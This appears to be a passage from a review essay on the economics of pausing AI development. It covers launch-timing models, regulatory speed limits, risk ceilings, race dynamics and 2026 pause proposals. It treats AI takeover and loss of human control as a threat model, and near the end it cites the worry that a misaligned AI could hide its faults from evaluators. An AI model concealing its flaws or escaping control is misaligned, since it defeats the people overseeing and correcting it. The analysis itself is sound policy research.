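A fairly small concern for future people can also delay the launch by years. One reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% safety progress, the launch moved from eight months away to 11 years away. Average life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the launch risk fell from about 19% to 6%. The delay grows so much because life expectancy changes slowly near its maximum, so people can wait much longer without giving up much of it.

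### What if safety does not improve as expected?

The other main weakness is that Binder, Houlden and Bostrom all assume safety progress cuts the risk by a predictable percentage each year. No one has measured how quickly the risk of an AI catastrophe falls, and progress on known faults in today's models is only indirect evidence. A pause might also slow safety research if researchers need stronger systems to learn from.

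Suppose the planner expects safety work to reduce a 50% risk by 10% a year, and so waits 9.4 years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, it will still be 46% at launch. Average life expectancy will be about 610 years, compared with 700 if the planner had launched at once. For someone concerned mainly with humanity's survival, this slower progress would be a reason to wait longer. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the launch would be delayed under Binder's rule until the risk from launching had fallen to about 9%, which would take about 170 years.

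Critics also objected that Bostrom gives no probability that medical advances will extend lives without superintelligence, although his own tables show that such advances could justify a much longer wait. Bostrom agreed that they would favour waiting but said they had been slow so far. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed them up, and saw this as another reason to pause late rather than early.

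A planner can learn about both kinds of progress while waiting. In the basic model, the planner launches once the risk falls to a fixed limit, and each year of progress brings the risk closer to that limit. Reconsidering every year therefore doesn't lead the planner to keep postponing the launch, as another reader worried it would. But if progress is slower than expected, the limit changes. In the example above, a planner who cares only about living people and discovers after two years that the true rate is 1% should launch immediately, at a risk of 49%.

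## Setting the pace when the speed of learning is unknown

The planners in the sequential models know how quickly evidence will arrive or how fast safety work will lower the danger. A real regulator doesn't know either rate, and may know less about them than the companies it regulates.

Two lines of work from 2026 look for rules with the best guarantee, meaning the best result in the worst case that the regulator can't rule out. Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this idea to information about danger, and Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies it to safety progress. (Li Gan, of Texas A&M University, is not the Joshua Gans who modelled learning from use.)

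### A limit on speed

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm develops a technology and can increase its scale but never reduce it. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a larger scale increases the benefit or the harm. Evidence comes from both scaling up and the passage of time, and the two can interact. For example, a side effect might appear only after people have used the technology widely for several years.

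The firm sees all the evidence the regulator sees and possibly more. It is more willing than the regulator to take risks, because it bears only part of the harm or keeps an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what else the firm will learn, and may not know exactly how the firm's interests differ from society's.

An *adaptive speed limit* is a cap on the technology's scale in each period. Below the cap, the firm chooses its scale freely and pays no tax. The cap never falls, but how fast it rises depends on what the regulator has learned. The regulator sets the cap by working out how quickly it would scale up the technology if it ran the project itself with only its own information.

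In a made-up example, AI used at full scale brings society a benefit of 1 a year if it is safe and a loss of 3 a year if it is harmful. Both are proportional to the scale of use. The chance that AI is harmful is 20%, and the firm bears only half of the loss. The example covers two years, and using AI at a tenth of full scale in the first year reveals whether it is harmful.

| Plan | Value to society | Value to the firm |
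|---|---|---|
| Full scale from the start | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| A tenth of full scale, then full scale if AI is safe | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The firm would go to full scale at once, although society does almost twice as well with a small start. The speed limit is therefore a tenth of full scale in the first year. In the second year it rises to full scale if AI is safe and stays at a tenth if not. This keeps the option of halting, because society is left with only a tenth of the harm if the news is bad. If society could learn the same thing just by waiting, the best limit for the first year would be zero, and the plan would be worth 0.80.

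### Why the speed limit gives the best guarantee

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other rule, including any schedule of taxes, has a better worst case. This holds for every way the firm might learn, whether or not the regulator knows the firm's preferences.

The proof starts from the possibility that the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't. No rule can then do better than the regulator running the project itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The harder part is to show that the speed limit never does worse. If the firm goes as fast as the limit allows, society gets the regulator's own plan. If the firm goes more slowly, it has either seen bad news or decided to wait for more information. Since the firm likes risk more than society does, any reason good enough for the firm to slow down is also good enough for society.

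In a one-year version of the example with no trial, the regulator allows full scale, which is worth 0.2 to society on average. Suppose the firm first runs a private test. A quarter of the time, the test raises the firm's estimate of the chance of harm to 50%, and otherwise it lowers the estimate to 10%. The firm holds back when its estimate is above 40%, although holding back is better for society whenever the estimate is above 25%. The firm therefore holds back only after a bad result, and the average value to society rises to 0.45.

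The drawback of this guarantee is that a regulator who puts the chance of harm at 30% sets the cap at zero, even if the firm has good private evidence that AI is safe. A tax of 0.375 would be better if the regulator knew that the firm bears exactly half of the loss, because the firm would then go ahead only when the chance of harm was below 25%. But a firm that cared almost nothing about the harm would pay the tax and go ahead at 30%, with an expected loss to society of 0.2. The speed limit prevents that loss even if the regulator doesn't know how much the firm cares about the harm.

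Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, reaches a similar result for consumption that affects other people. The policy with the best worst-case outcome is a ceiling on consumption if the effect is harmful and a floor if it is beneficial, though a uniform tax or subsidy can be best when the regulator knows more.

### A rule the regulator will want to keep

A regulator may announce a strict rule and later abandon it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other rule would do at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Their second theorem is that when the regulator knows neither the firm's preferences nor how it learns, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee. The proof assumes a finite number of possible scales.

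Suppose a rule charged the firm less as it got closer to the cap. The discount would encourage the firm to keep advancing even after bad news, so the regulator would later want to remove it. A firm that expected this might change its behaviour to influence the next rule. Under the speed limit, the regulator has nothing to gain from changing the rule later.

Both theorems still hold if a harmful technology can become safe over time, as it might through safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a technology is at least as hard to make safe at a larger scale as at a smaller one. A slower pace then allows more time for safety progress as well as for gathering information.

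### Quotas and taxes

In *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), learning comes only from developing the technology, and the regulator also values tax revenue. The rule with the best guarantee charges an entry fee, adds no further tax as development continues, and sets a hard quota on how far development can go. Without further tax, the firm is free to respond to bad news, and the quota protects society if the firm becomes too optimistic. The 2026 model ignores revenue, so its speed limit needs no fee.

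The 2024 paper also describes the worst case without a quota. The firm learns only through occasional bad news, and each stretch without any makes it just confident enough to continue, although society would stop given the same evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this *weak optimism* and consider it natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme.

For example, suppose a beneficial technology is worth 1 per unit of development to both the firm and society. A harmful one costs the firm 1 per unit, and costs society the same amount plus a tenth of the square of the development level. A firm that is 51% sure the technology is beneficial will develop it as far as it can. The expected loss to society is 4.7 at level 10 and 488 at level 100. With a tax of 0.5 per unit, the firm must be 75% sure before it continues, but the loss can still grow without limit. A tax that rises steeply enough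 with the level of development would eventually stop the firm, and a quota is the extreme case of such a tax.

If the regulator is also learning, it should adjust the quota as its beliefs change. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2025), a later version of the paper, adds that of all the rules with the best guarantee, only this moving quota works when the regulator can't commit in advance.

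All these guarantees depend on the regulator's beliefs about the danger. A regulator who agreed with the worried forecasters described earlier could set a very different speed limit from one who agreed with the sceptics, and both limits would satisfy the theorems. The models also assume that people survive the harm, so a limit meant to prevent extinction would have to rely on evidence from laboratories or smaller accidents.

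Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the speed limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They support limits in theory, but they judge the 2023 pause letter premature and say that AI may still be some way from justifying any policy action.

### A cap on danger and a cap on delay

Gan considers a regulator who wants to make two promises. A *risk ceiling* limits the chance of catastrophe in any month, and a *development deadline* sets the latest date for reaching each level of AI capability, so that a rival doesn't overtake. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is. If it is productive, a short delay makes AI much safer, but if it is weak, meeting the same ceiling could require years of delay.

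The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·F′]·e^(−S).

AI capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 and rises at speed F′. The monthly state hazard is h(F). The step hazard, k(F), is measured per unit of added capability, so multiplying it by F′ gives a monthly figure. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of ln 2 (about 0.69) in S halves the hazard.

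Learning in Gan's sense is therefore safety progress. The regulator gets no new information along the way. It commits at the start to a rule that has to work at every level of research productivity it can't rule out.

A ceiling c requires the final AI's hazard to be no higher than c. Even if the lab stopped advancing, the hazard would still include h(1)·e^(−S), so the lab needs at least ln[h(1)/c] of safety knowledge. Let m be the fastest possible monthly growth of that knowledge at the expected productivity, and let a be actual productivity as a multiple of the expected level. Development must then take at least

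T = ln[h(1)/c] / (a·m)

months. The lab can pause or reorder its research, but it can't finish sooner and still respect the ceiling.

### The scenario and where its numbers come from

The main inputs to Gan's numerical scenario are judgments from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The forecasting group gave them as examples and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of development and the difficulty of making AI safe. They are

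- 18 months at full speed from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task;
- a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during those months;
- a 40% chance if the government caps each company's risk, based on independent assessments;
- about a year for China to catch up if American companies stopped advancing.

Gan adds that computing power doubles every six months and that a lab normally uses 50% of it for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. He treats the fall from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause with safety research at its usual share. This implies that a month of such research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Gan therefore infers the expected productivity of safety research from two judgments about risk, and nobody has measured it.

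The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or roughly 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.

Using all of the lab's computing power for safety would increase the safety share 20-fold but, because of diminishing returns, speed up the research only 2.7-fold. Each halving would then take 2.9 months, so the research would take at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 months of full-speed development plus a year. The lab therefore cannot keep both promises if productivity is below 57% of the expected level (17.2/30).

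### Learn first, then replay

A lab that can meet the ceiling in 17.2 months may still be unable to keep both promises, because it also has to develop the AI. Gan therefore proposes a plan that does both, called *learn-then-replay*. For a year, the lab uses all its computing power for safety research and doesn't advance its AI. It then follows its original development path exactly one year late.

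This is possible because the lab's computing power quadruples in a year, which cuts the original path's share from 50% to 12.5%. In the strictest version, the other 87.5% goes to safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30. Under this plan, the lab keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the expected level.

| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can it make both promises? | Loss of services over five years | Catastrophe risk at that productivity |
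|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% of expected | No | | |
| Between 57% and 69% | Unknown | | |
| 69% | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 100% | Yes | 4.1% | 8% |

The last row uses the least strict version of the plan, which needs only 7.5 months of initial research. If the regulator used the strictest version and productivity turned out to be 100% of the expected level, the risk would be 2%. But over two years, customers lose all of their services under the strictest version, compared with about half under the least strict. Better evidence about productivity is therefore valuable even if it doesn't make AI safer, because it lets the regulator choose a less strict version.

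The 8% in the third row compares with a 75% risk at full speed, but the 75% assumes that safety research is as productive as expected. If it were half as productive, the risk at full speed would also be higher, at about 94%.

The 8% chance of catastrophe is also specific to this plan. The two promises alone would allow a chance as high as 77%, which is the result of a hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months. The plan's risk is much lower because its hazard reaches that ceiling only at the very end.

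The plan works well partly because safety knowledge from the first year still protects much stronger models. If half of that knowledge lost its value as AI advanced, the plan would need productivity to be 7% above the expected level. Evidence would still be needed if development were slower. If full-speed development took 36 months, the strictest plan would need 59% of the expected productivity but would give up 43% of five-year services.

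### When a later pause is better

A month's pause is worthwhile if the safety knowledge it adds prevents more danger later than the pause adds while it lasts. Gan writes the net benefit as

m·A − w,

where m is now the monthly growth of safety knowledge during the pause, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. With the usual amount of safety research, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 at the start, or 0.117. It falls as development proceeds and is negative after month 15.9. By then the AI is already dangerous, and there is little danger left ahead for new knowledge to prevent.

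A later pause can be better if stronger AI makes safety research more productive or if early knowledge loses its value. The next table shows a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability research budget to safety. The risk at full speed is 75% in every row.

| Research productivity by the end | Early knowledge that remains useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
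|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Starting late makes a noticeable difference only in the last row. Bostrom's recommendation to pause once the system exists relies on a much larger jump in research productivity, so this table doesn't refute it. But a moderate improvement in productivity does not by itself justify waiting.

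A ceiling also restricts when the pause can happen, because later research can't undo an earlier violation. With the assumptions in the last row and a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, both promises hold only if the pause starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Earlier pauses leave the final models with too little protection, and later ones begin after the hazard has passed the ceiling. At the scenario's own ceiling, no 12-month pause of this kind satisfies both promises.

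### When slowing down adds danger

Limiting the monthly risk of catastrophe doesn't limit the total risk, which also depends on how many months the risk lasts. A risk of 4% a month for 20 months gives a 55% chance of catastrophe, while 1% a month for 100 months gives 63%. If safety research is weak, a lab that slows down to stay below a monthly ceiling may therefore accumulate more risk than one that goes at full speed. In one set of runs, Gan kept the total risk at full speed at 75% and reduced research productivity to a quarter of the expected level. Slowing down to stay below the ceiling raised the total risk to 95% and delayed development by 52 months.

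A regulator can instead fix how the lab divides its computing power. This makes the delay predictable but lets the risk vary with how productive safety research is. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the risk from 75% to about 80%, because the lab spends longer at each dangerous level.

A 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by almost five percentage points even then. The early AI is not very dangerous, and the lab would have more computing power afterwards, so it would pass through the most dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that a faster advance doesn't make each step more dangerous, and many people who worry about sudden progress would dispute that.

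### What if the danger is lower?

Many forecasters put the risk far below 75%, so Gan repeated the analysis for full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. The required productivity was still 57% for any plan and 69% for the strictest version of learn-then-replay, because the ceiling fell in proportion to the full-speed risk. A regulator who kept the original ceiling would need much less safety research, as shown in the last column, which applies the minimum-time formula at the expected productivity.

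| Full-speed risk | Ceiling in Gan's reruns, per month | Minimum time with that ceiling | Minimum time with the original ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 17.2 months | 17.2 months |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 17.2 months | 10.5 months |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 17.2 months | 6.2 months |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 17.2 months | 3.2 months |

The reruns therefore show that reducing a small danger 57-fold takes as long as reducing a large one by the same factor, but not that the case for delay is equally strong for both. Whether a 5% risk justifies that effort depends on how society weighs safety against services, and Gan doesn't convert one into the other.

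### What the regulator has to observe

| | Adaptive speed limit | Ceiling and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Society does at least as well as under the regulator's own plan, however the firm learns | Monthly danger and delay both stay below fixed limits |
| Not guaranteed | Any particular level of safety | A low total risk |
| What the regulator must know at the start | Its own beliefs and how its own evidence will arrive | How dangerous AI would be without safety research, and the lowest possible productivity of that research |
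| What it must observe | The scale of the technology | The monthly danger and the date of each advance |

A regulator can measure an AI system's scale more easily than its danger. It could measure the computing power that a company uses for training, although two equally large systems may not be equally dangerous. No instrument measures the monthly chance of losing control of AI. Even 30 months without a catastrophe would show only, by the rule of three, that this chance is below about 10%, which is twice the scenario's ceiling.

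Independent assessors would therefore have to judge the danger from inside the companies. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run system of this kind ideal, because it would slow AI only when that reduces risk. But the project warns that companies would press the assessors for favourable judgments and that a government could use the system to punish companies it disliked. Limits on computing power are cruder but harder to manipulate.

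Learn-then-replay also requires the regulator to check that computing power reserved for safety doesn't go to capability research. The AI Futures Project expects the two kinds of research to be very hard to tell apart, because much research serves both purposes. It suggests making companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that secretly worked on capabilities would then pay for the work alone but share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety research, which could make it less useful.

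Another difficulty is that firms may be able to hide new capabilities until they release them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that share the risk of a disaster when their AI gets ahead of safety. Whether the firms race or hold back depends on the danger, their profits and the speed of safety progress, and in some cases also on what each expects the other to do. Holding back is harder to sustain when they can hide new capabilities.

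Neither guarantee accounts for this rivalry, since Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a single firm and Gan represents the rival only by a deadline. Gan's companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) extends the hazard model to two countries. In its scenario, a 36-month pause by both countries leaves a 10.3% chance of catastrophe, most of it from the lagging country, whose safety research is slower. If that country's safety research matches the leader's, the chance falls to 1.5%.

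## What waiting costs and whether it can be undone

Waiting keeps a decision open, perhaps only for a limited time, but it also brings losses. Those counted so far are mainly forgone growth and, for people alive today, deaths from ageing that an earlier launch might have prevented. Delay also prolongs exposure to other dangers, gives rivals a chance to act first, and may let unused computing power build up. A society that decides to wait may also find it hard to reverse that decision later.

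### Other dangers during a delay

In a model, other dangers lower the chance that humanity survives long enough to decide. In an early estimate of how much this matters, McAleese (*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, 2022) guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this chance by about one percentage point. On these numbers, a year's delay reduces the total risk if other dangers add less than about one point.

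McAleese took estimates of the other dangers from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage are state hazards, and together they add about 0.003% risk a year, roughly 300 times less than the risk a year of research would remove. If these were the only threats, McAleese thought, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

New technologies are a larger threat. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers of human origin, and 1 in 50 for other such dangers, or about 8% in total. An aligned superintelligence might prevent these, which is a reason to want it before they arise. But 8% spread evenly over a century is less than 0.1% a year. Under Binder's rule, with a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, adding these dangers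 to the state hazards shortens the best wait from about 74 years to 40.

All these inputs are rough guesses, and assuming that risk is spread evenly over time may make delay look better than it is, because the danger from engineered pandemics could rise quickly if weaker AI systems make pathogens easier to design. McAleese preferred to slow several dangerous technologies at once while speeding up protective ones, so that delaying AI would not leave people more exposed to other dangers.

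### When slower progress raises the total risk

McAleese considered a delay to AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, asked what happens if technological progress as a whole speeds up or slows down. In their first model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Humanity's chance of never destroying itself is e^(−X), where

X = ∫ [δ(A)/s(A)] dA.

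Here s(A) is the speed at which technology passes through level A, so 1/s(A) is the time spent there. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level and so reduces X. A society that stops permanently at a level with any danger will eventually suffer a catastrophe. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

This helps only if later technology is safer, or if people make it so. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, so the hazard rate may rise at first and then fall. If gamma is above 1, safety spending grows fast enough to give humanity some chance of surviving indefinitely. With log utility, where gamma is 1, the hazard rate falls too slowly and catastrophe is eventually certain. So the high gamma that makes Jones's planner cautious about AI also makes lasting safety possible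 here.

In their numerical example, gamma is 1.5, growth is 2% and the hazard rate today is about 0.1% a year. The chance of long-run survival is 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year halt to technological progress would lower it by about 0.6 points. If humanity also faced a separate 10% risk from launching a superintelligence, the halt would raise the overall chance of survival if it cut that risk below 9.1%.

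The argument changes when the danger comes from the advances themselves. Suppose that doubling the speed of progress multiplies the yearly danger from new advances by 2^ζ (zeta). Since each advance then takes half as long, the total danger is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). Speed makes no difference to the total if ζ is 1, but if ζ is above 1, faster progress makes each advance more dangerous, perhaps because developers have less time to learn from the previous one.

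For example, take a stretch of progress that normally lasts ten years, with a state hazard of 0.1% a year and a 4% risk from the advances at normal speed. These are approximate risks:

| Speed (normal = 1) | From time spent | From advances, if ζ = 2 | Total, if ζ = 2 | Total, if ζ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 8% | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| ½ | 2% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| ¼ | 4% | 1% | 5% | 8% |

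If ζ is 2, half speed is safest, and going even slower adds more danger than it removes. A newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, took this to mean that slowing down doesn't reduce long-term risk. But it quotes a passage from the paper that allows for the case in the middle columns, where faster growth makes the advances more dangerous and the safest speed is limited.

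A safety response by society makes faster progress look better. Once people are sacrificing consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below

1 + β/(γ − 1),

where β is roughly the percentage by which the hazard falls when society gives up 1% of its consumption. With β and gamma both at 2, the limit is 3. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model overstates this effect, because one safety measure protects against any number of simultaneous experiments. That is realistic for testing sewage for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

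Their result is a weak argument against a pause limited to AI, because it concerns accelerating all technology, and they accept that slowing particular dangerous technologies may reduce risk. In one of their examples, protective policies and tools improve on a fixed schedule, however fast other technology advances. Speeding up the other technology can then turn a future with some chance of survival into certain catastrophe. AI would resemble this case if safety research needs calendar time. They also assume that policy responds well to danger, though they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy is far from optimal. Their planner already knows how dangerous each level of technology is, so waiting has no value as a way to learn.

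### When a rival can end the wait

A country that waits may lose its choice because another country acts first. Tan's model shows how this can remove the value of waiting even when both countries fear a catastrophe. V, I and π mean the same as before, but now the country that deploys first gets all of V. An unsafe AGI costs each country D, whoever deployed it. The expected results are

- for the first country, πV − (1 − π)D − I;
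- for the second country, −(1 − π)D.

A catastrophe causes each country the same loss whether it goes first or second, so the loss cancels out when the country compares the two. Each country therefore deploys once V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

In the earlier example, where π is 95% and D is 50 times I, a planner acting for both countries would wait until V reached 6.3 times I. A country with no rival, counting only its own losses, would wait until V reached 3.7 times I, while two rival countries would deploy at 1.05 times I.

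Suppose V is 3 and I is 1. Going first is worth −0.65, going second is worth −2.5, and if neither country deploys, both get zero. Each country deploys at an expected loss to avoid the larger loss from going second. Tan calls the range of V from 1.05 to 3.7 the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range because it raises the upper limit without changing the lower one.

This gets worse when each country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If each thinks its own AGI is 95% likely to be safe and its rival's only 90%, each would deploy even an AGI with no economic value to stop the other from deploying first.

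The weak point is the assumption that the rival will deploy if one's own country doesn't. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes countries choosing whether to start a race, while this race is already under way, but that is a political judgement that doesn't follow from the equations.

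Waiting regains its value if the rival can't deploy or has less reason to. Reliable monitoring could show the leader that its rival is still some way behind, and the leader could then weigh the danger as if it were alone. It can do this only while its lead lasts, and Gan's deadline is based on a lead of fixed length. Near the end, monitoring can backfire, because a country that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system.

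Tan therefore combines monitoring with a promise to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 42% of the prize would raise the rivals' threshold from 1.05 to 6.3, the same as the planner's. Requiring the winner to post a deposit, which it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, could have the same effect, but the deposit would have to be 100 times the cost of deployment. Tan concedes that nobody could post enough to cover the loss of the world, and thinks deposits would work best for disasters that people survive.

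Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar trap for companies. Above a critical market size, companies race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Mechanisms that commit companies to restraint can sometimes help.

### Computing power that builds up during a pause

If a pause stops developers from training stronger models but doesn't stop manufacturers from making chips, developers could advance much faster once the pause ends. In a July 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that if an international agreement collapsed, the race might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. McAleese worried instead that cheap hardware would let more organisations build a superintelligence, including some that couldn't afford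 safety work.

The added danger from this build-up depends on ζ. Suppose computing power quadruples during a one-year pause, as in Gan's scenario, and progress is four times as fast afterwards. If ζ is 1, the next advances are no more dangerous than they would have been without the pause. If ζ is 1.5, they are twice as dangerous, so the year of safety work has to halve the danger just to offset the increase.

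Critics of this argument point out that demand for AI pays for many of the new chips, data centres and power plants, so a pause that reduced expected profits would also slow this build-up. Regulators could also limit how fast AI advances after a pause, which would keep developers from using all the spare computing power at once. The danger is greatest if the pause ends because an agreement breaks down, since nobody may then be able to enforce such a limit.

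### Can society reverse a decision to wait?

The case for waiting assumes that society can still go ahead if what it learns is reassuring. But a ban could outlast the reasons for it if companies and officials came to depend on it, or if its supporters demanded more proof of safety than anyone could supply. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett argued in 2024 that societies usually regulate new technologies too much, and he struggled to name one that they clearly regulate too little. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt offered synthetic biology and experiments that make pathogens more dangerous as examples.

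The earlier example of a one-year wait, with log utility and an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10%, can show how much this matters. Suppose now that the year of research will reveal for certain whether the AI is lethal, but that the pause may become permanent even if the AI is safe. Waiting is better than adopting at once only if the chance of getting stuck is below these limits:

| Chance that the AI is lethal | Highest acceptable chance of a permanent pause |
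|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 74% |

Someone who thinks AI is probably safe therefore has good reason to worry about a ban that nobody can lift, much more than someone who thinks AI is very dangerous. If society were stuck with a ban for fifty years instead of forever, the limit at a 10% risk would rise from 18% to about 29%.

A pause can also come at the wrong time. If voters or foreign governments will tolerate only one year of delay, a year used early won't be available later. In Bostrom's scenario where safety progress surges once the dangerous system exists, the first year of work on that system would cut a 50% risk to about 28%. A year of ordinary progress, which lowers risk by a tenth, would cut it only to 45%. McAleese expected alignment research to become more relevant as superintelligence approached, because researchers would know better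 which techniques the superintelligence would use. An early pause might make a later one easier by creating the necessary institutions, but if it produced nothing useful, it could make people less willing to try again.

### Would the same argument have delayed the industrial revolution?

Barnett raised a broader objection in February 2024. If delaying AI is good because it keeps options open, the same reasoning would seem to support delaying any large change, including changes that few people now wish had come later, such as the industrial revolution and much social and moral progress.

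In the discussion that followed, a commenter named emre kaplan stressed that people are still learning about AI and will probably be unable to reverse its effects. Kaplan thought a 2% better chance of an excellent future was worth far more than reaching it ten years sooner. That depends on how heavily the future is discounted. Without discounting, a ten-year delay loses almost nothing of a future that lasts a million years, but at a 2% discount rate it loses 18% of the future's value. Another commenter, Michael_PJ, doubted that people before the industrial revolution could have used extra time to learn anything helpful, and added that a good outcome doesn't prove that caution beforehand would have been wrong.

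Barnett's example refutes the simple rule that society should delay every large, irreversible change. But people discovered factory smoke and dangerous working conditions mainly by building factories, so waiting would have taught them little about either. People were also still alive to clean the air and pass labour laws. The case for delaying AI is different if an early mistake could kill everybody, because no later generation could correct it.

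This reply depends on premises that Barnett rejects. Barnett thinks alignment will probably be fairly easy and expects even misaligned AIs to work within existing institutions. Barnett also regards AIs as possible successors with moral value of their own, and so does not think a world in which they replaced humans would be as empty as one after an asteroid strike. But Barnett would not accept a 40-percentage-point increase in the chance of extinction in exchange for a cure for ageing, so the disagreement is partly about how large the danger is.

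### Proposals for pausing later

Several proposals from 2026 try to make a pause possible when it would be most useful. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Governments would invest now in the ability to pause, and decide later whether to use it. Development could continue in the meantime, so society would still learn by doing. The investment would be wasted if leaders were unwilling to use the tools, or if a dangerous system appeared before the tools were ready.

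The AI Futures Project proposed a much longer wait in *AI 2040: Plan A*, also from July 2026. According to Axios' *First look*, the group wants the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan includes a pause in the mid-2030s, once AI is better than top human experts, and the countries would have the option to extend it indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment. The economy would lose less than under a complete halt, because society would keep using AI systems good enough to make it grow extremely fast.

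Under the plan, the slowdown is also meant to be reversible. If the agreement failed, the countries would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that the race would resume with no more computing power than before. Other effects would be harder to undo. The plan requires companies to publish almost all their research and lets other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, and nobody can withdraw knowledge that rivals have already used.

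Verification could be cheap. The authors estimate that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new one. Political agreement is a bigger obstacle. They put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

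Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a narrower proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but suggests that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This short option to wait recurs with each such model. The delay sacrifices little, and it comes when researchers can study the model itself.

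The value of waiting 90 days depends on how much people can find out in that time. On Bostrom's optimistic schedule, 90 days of work on a new system would reduce a 50% risk to 37%, with time for one of his tests. If the work reduced risk at an ordinary rate of 10% a year, the risk would still be almost 49%. Kokotajlo had argued in July that a few months would probably not be enough, because a capable misaligned AI could hide its faults until it was too late to correct them. Amodei's plan also calls for outside testing and for government power to block risky training. Without that power, a bad result during the 90 days might not stop the next model.
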